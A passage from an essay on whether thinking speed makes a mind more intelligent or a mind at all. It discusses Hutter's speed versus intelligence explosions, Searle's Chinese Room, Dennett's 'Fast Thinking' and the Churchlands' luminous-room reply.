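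Hutter agrees that speed does not separate people from dogs, since people are more intelligent without being faster. Deutsch gave Patel the example of a dog that gets stuck in a bush and shakes itself until it comes free. Thinking a million times as fast would only make the dog decide to shake itself sooner, because it has no notion of making matters worse for a moment in order to get out.

Speed can replace insight only if a mind already has some way of searching, and only while the search is small. Suppose a dog can try out moves in its imagination, and getting free takes five moves in the right order, with ten to choose from each time. The dog would need up to 28 hours to run through all 100,000 possible sequences at one a second, but only a tenth of a second at a million times that speed. If getting free took 15 moves, even the fast dog would need up to 32 years. In either case, the dog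 would have to be able to imagine a sequence of moves, keep track of which sequences it had tried and recognise the one that worked.

Vinge's example is therefore a good objection to the view that speed alone produces intelligence, but it doesn't refute Deutsch, who attributes the dog's failure to its program. The example also makes it natural to put worms, dogs, people and superintelligent machines on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* disputes that intelligence has such a linear ordering. An AI system that proves theorems but fails at something any child can do has no obvious place on the scale, and the question of how far above or below a person it ranks may have no answer.

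### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, asked what would change if an agent (anything that observes and acts) became faster, and found that the effect depends on whether its surroundings speed up too. A trader, for example, might see one new price a second and be able to take 1,000 steps of thought in that time.

| What runs ten times as fast | Prices per second | Steps of thought per second | Steps of thought per price |
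|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| the market | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| the trader | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| both | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

If a trader and the surrounding world both speed up equally, the trader makes the same decisions, only sooner. Without an outside clock, nobody could tell that anything had changed. Hutter imagines a virtual world of simulated people. If its owners speed up the whole simulation, the inhabitants notice nothing unless they can see out. If they can, the people outside seem to have become slower, but no less intelligent.

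If only the market speeds up, the trader has more information for each decision and less time to think about it, which has the same effect as slowing the trader down. But faster surroundings can also help. Someone who spends the day waiting for colleagues to reply would get more done if they replied faster.

If only the trader speeds up, the trader can think more about each price, which should improve the decisions up to a point. But if there is time for 10,000 steps per price and the best possible forecast from the latest price takes 2,000, the other 8,000 are wasted. Hutter thinks there might be a limit to how much an agent can do with little information, but he is less sure of this than he is that an agent with little computing power can use only so much information.

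Hutter uses these cases to separate two events that people often treat as one. In a *speed explosion*, computing power grows very rapidly. In an *intelligence explosion*, intelligence grows rapidly until it is far beyond the human level. For the speed explosion, he quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky. If AIs working as researchers double their own speed every two years of subjective time, the doublings take two calendar years, then one year, then six months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. Hutter expects physical limits to stop this before the speed becomes infinite. The argument assumes that the researchers never have to wait for a factory or an experiment.

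Speeding up a virtual world need not make its inhabitants more intelligent. If the whole world sped up, they would do the same things as before. Their affairs would become too fast for outside observers to follow and would eventually look like noise. Using the extra computing to add inhabitants would not make any one of them think faster. The whole society might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more people take part.

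Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under this definition, intelligence has a limit in a simple enough world. In a world of only tic-tac-toe games, nobody could do better than the known perfect strategy, so extra speed would not help a player who had learned it. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching every line of play would take far more computing than anyone will ever have, so a faster player can keep improving without reaching it.

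Hutter distinguishes the two explosions but still thinks it isn't easy to separate speed from intelligence clearly, because many programs give better answers when they have more computing power. Running one of these programs unchanged on a faster computer produces a more intelligent decision by any given deadline. Other programs stop improving after a while, and more speed only brings the same answer sooner. Hutter also asks whether, of two programs that always give the same answers, the faster one is more intelligent. He does not answer directly, but by his own definition it would be more intelligent only if some of its environments rewarded quick answers.

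He suggests that the difference would be purely one of speed if intelligence has an upper limit and people are already close to it, which he doubts. People could then record what happened in a fast virtual world, play it back in slow motion and understand it. More generally, two minds differ only in speed if the slower one can follow a slowed-down recording of the faster one's thoughts. A dog and a person differ in more than speed, because a dog could watch a slow-motion recording of a chess game for years without learning anything about chess.

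### Does a very slow process still count as thought?

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a closed room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the instructions, which are a computer program, and passes out symbols that turn out to be good answers. He doesn't understand any Chinese, so he concludes that no computer could understand it just by running the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Alan Turing wrote a program in 1948 that a person could follow to play chess without knowing the game. Both cases raise the question of whether the person, the instructions and the paper together understand what the person alone does not.

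In *Fast Thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) answers Searle partly by arguing about speed. He distinguishes Searle's claim that no program could by itself produce a mind from the claim that no digital computer could control the kind of swift, intelligent activity that people engage in. Dennett rejects the first claim but thinks the second could be true, for the unmysterious reason that perhaps no computer could run the right program fast enough.

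Dennett begins with *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 novel about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. Somebody had objected that such beings could not have brains, because in a plane you can't connect each of five points to all the others without wires crossing. Dennett replies that signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights. A flat brain could compute anything a normal one could, but more slowly. He still regards speed as "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond can't look after itself.

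Dennett then speculates that neurons might use the molecules inside them to compute, in which case a computer would have to simulate those molecules and might never keep up. He admits that this is probably wrong, because the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás had told him that a molecule's effects spread through a cell too slowly for the neuron to benefit from the molecule's speed. Dennett also cites an estimate by Terrence Sejnowski that the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. LineShine is now far faster than that estimate for the brain, and language models answer questions faster than people can type. For conversation at least, the second claim now looks less likely to be true.

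Dennett imagines two machines running the same program, one of them a million times slower than the other and perhaps made of beer cans and string. They compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the world. If somebody threw the slow machine a ball that took one second to arrive, it would raise its hand 11 days later. Dennett thinks this could be a reason to say that only the fast machine is literally a mind.

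Dennett means speed relative to the surroundings, so he is not claiming that speed alone creates minds. In a universe where everything that mattered happened 100 times more slowly, an intelligent creature could also be 100 times slower and lose nothing. Hutter makes the same point with a virtual world. If the beer-can machine lived in a simulation that ran a million times slower than normal, it would catch the ball. Whether it has a mind would then depend on its surroundings, which is strange if having a mind is a fact about what goes on inside, but less strange if "mind" is partly a word for what a system can do. Even in our world, the slow machine could do some kinds of thinking. If it proved an important theorem after several centuries, mathematicians would be unlikely to reject the proof on the grounds that no thought had gone into it.

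In January 1990, *Scientific American* published a new version of Searle's argument together with a reply by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. The Churchlands imagined somebody in the 19th century who rejects the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. To refute it, he stands in a dark room and moves a magnet up and down. According to the theory, this should produce waves, but the room stays dark, so he concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. He is moving the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light, which needs more than 400 trillion oscillations a second. At one oscillation a second, the waves are about 300,000 kilometres long and much too weak for anyone to notice.

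The Churchlands argued that a process can be of the right kind even if a very slow and weak version of it seems to have nothing to do with the result. Searle's room can mislead us in the same way. If his instructions were those of a modern language model, he would spend 32,000 years on each word, and nobody has a reliable intuition about what such a room would understand. To hold a normal conversation, he would have to carry out about two trillion instructions a second, and our intuitions about a person who could do that are no better.

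Searle answered that the comparison fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, and physics explains how they produce everything we know about light. A program, in his view, is only a pattern of symbols and can cause nothing beyond the next step when a machine runs it. This defends his premise that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning, which no argument about speed can refute. Dennett replied that the question is whether a machine running the program has a mind, and that a running machine has physical effects too. Nobody, he said, thinks a program can do anything when it isn't running. Dennett later complained in *The New York Review of Books* that Searle kept asking which of his premises Dennett rejected, although Dennett had already answered in "Fast Thinking".

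The comparison has another weakness. The man will never produce visible light by waving his magnet once a second, however long he continues, because a slower oscillation makes a different wave. But a slower computer goes through the same states and reaches the same answer. The dark room therefore shows that speed can make a physical difference, and that people judge slow processes badly. It gives no reason to think that a slow computation lacks anything a fast one has, except the chance to respond before circumstances change.
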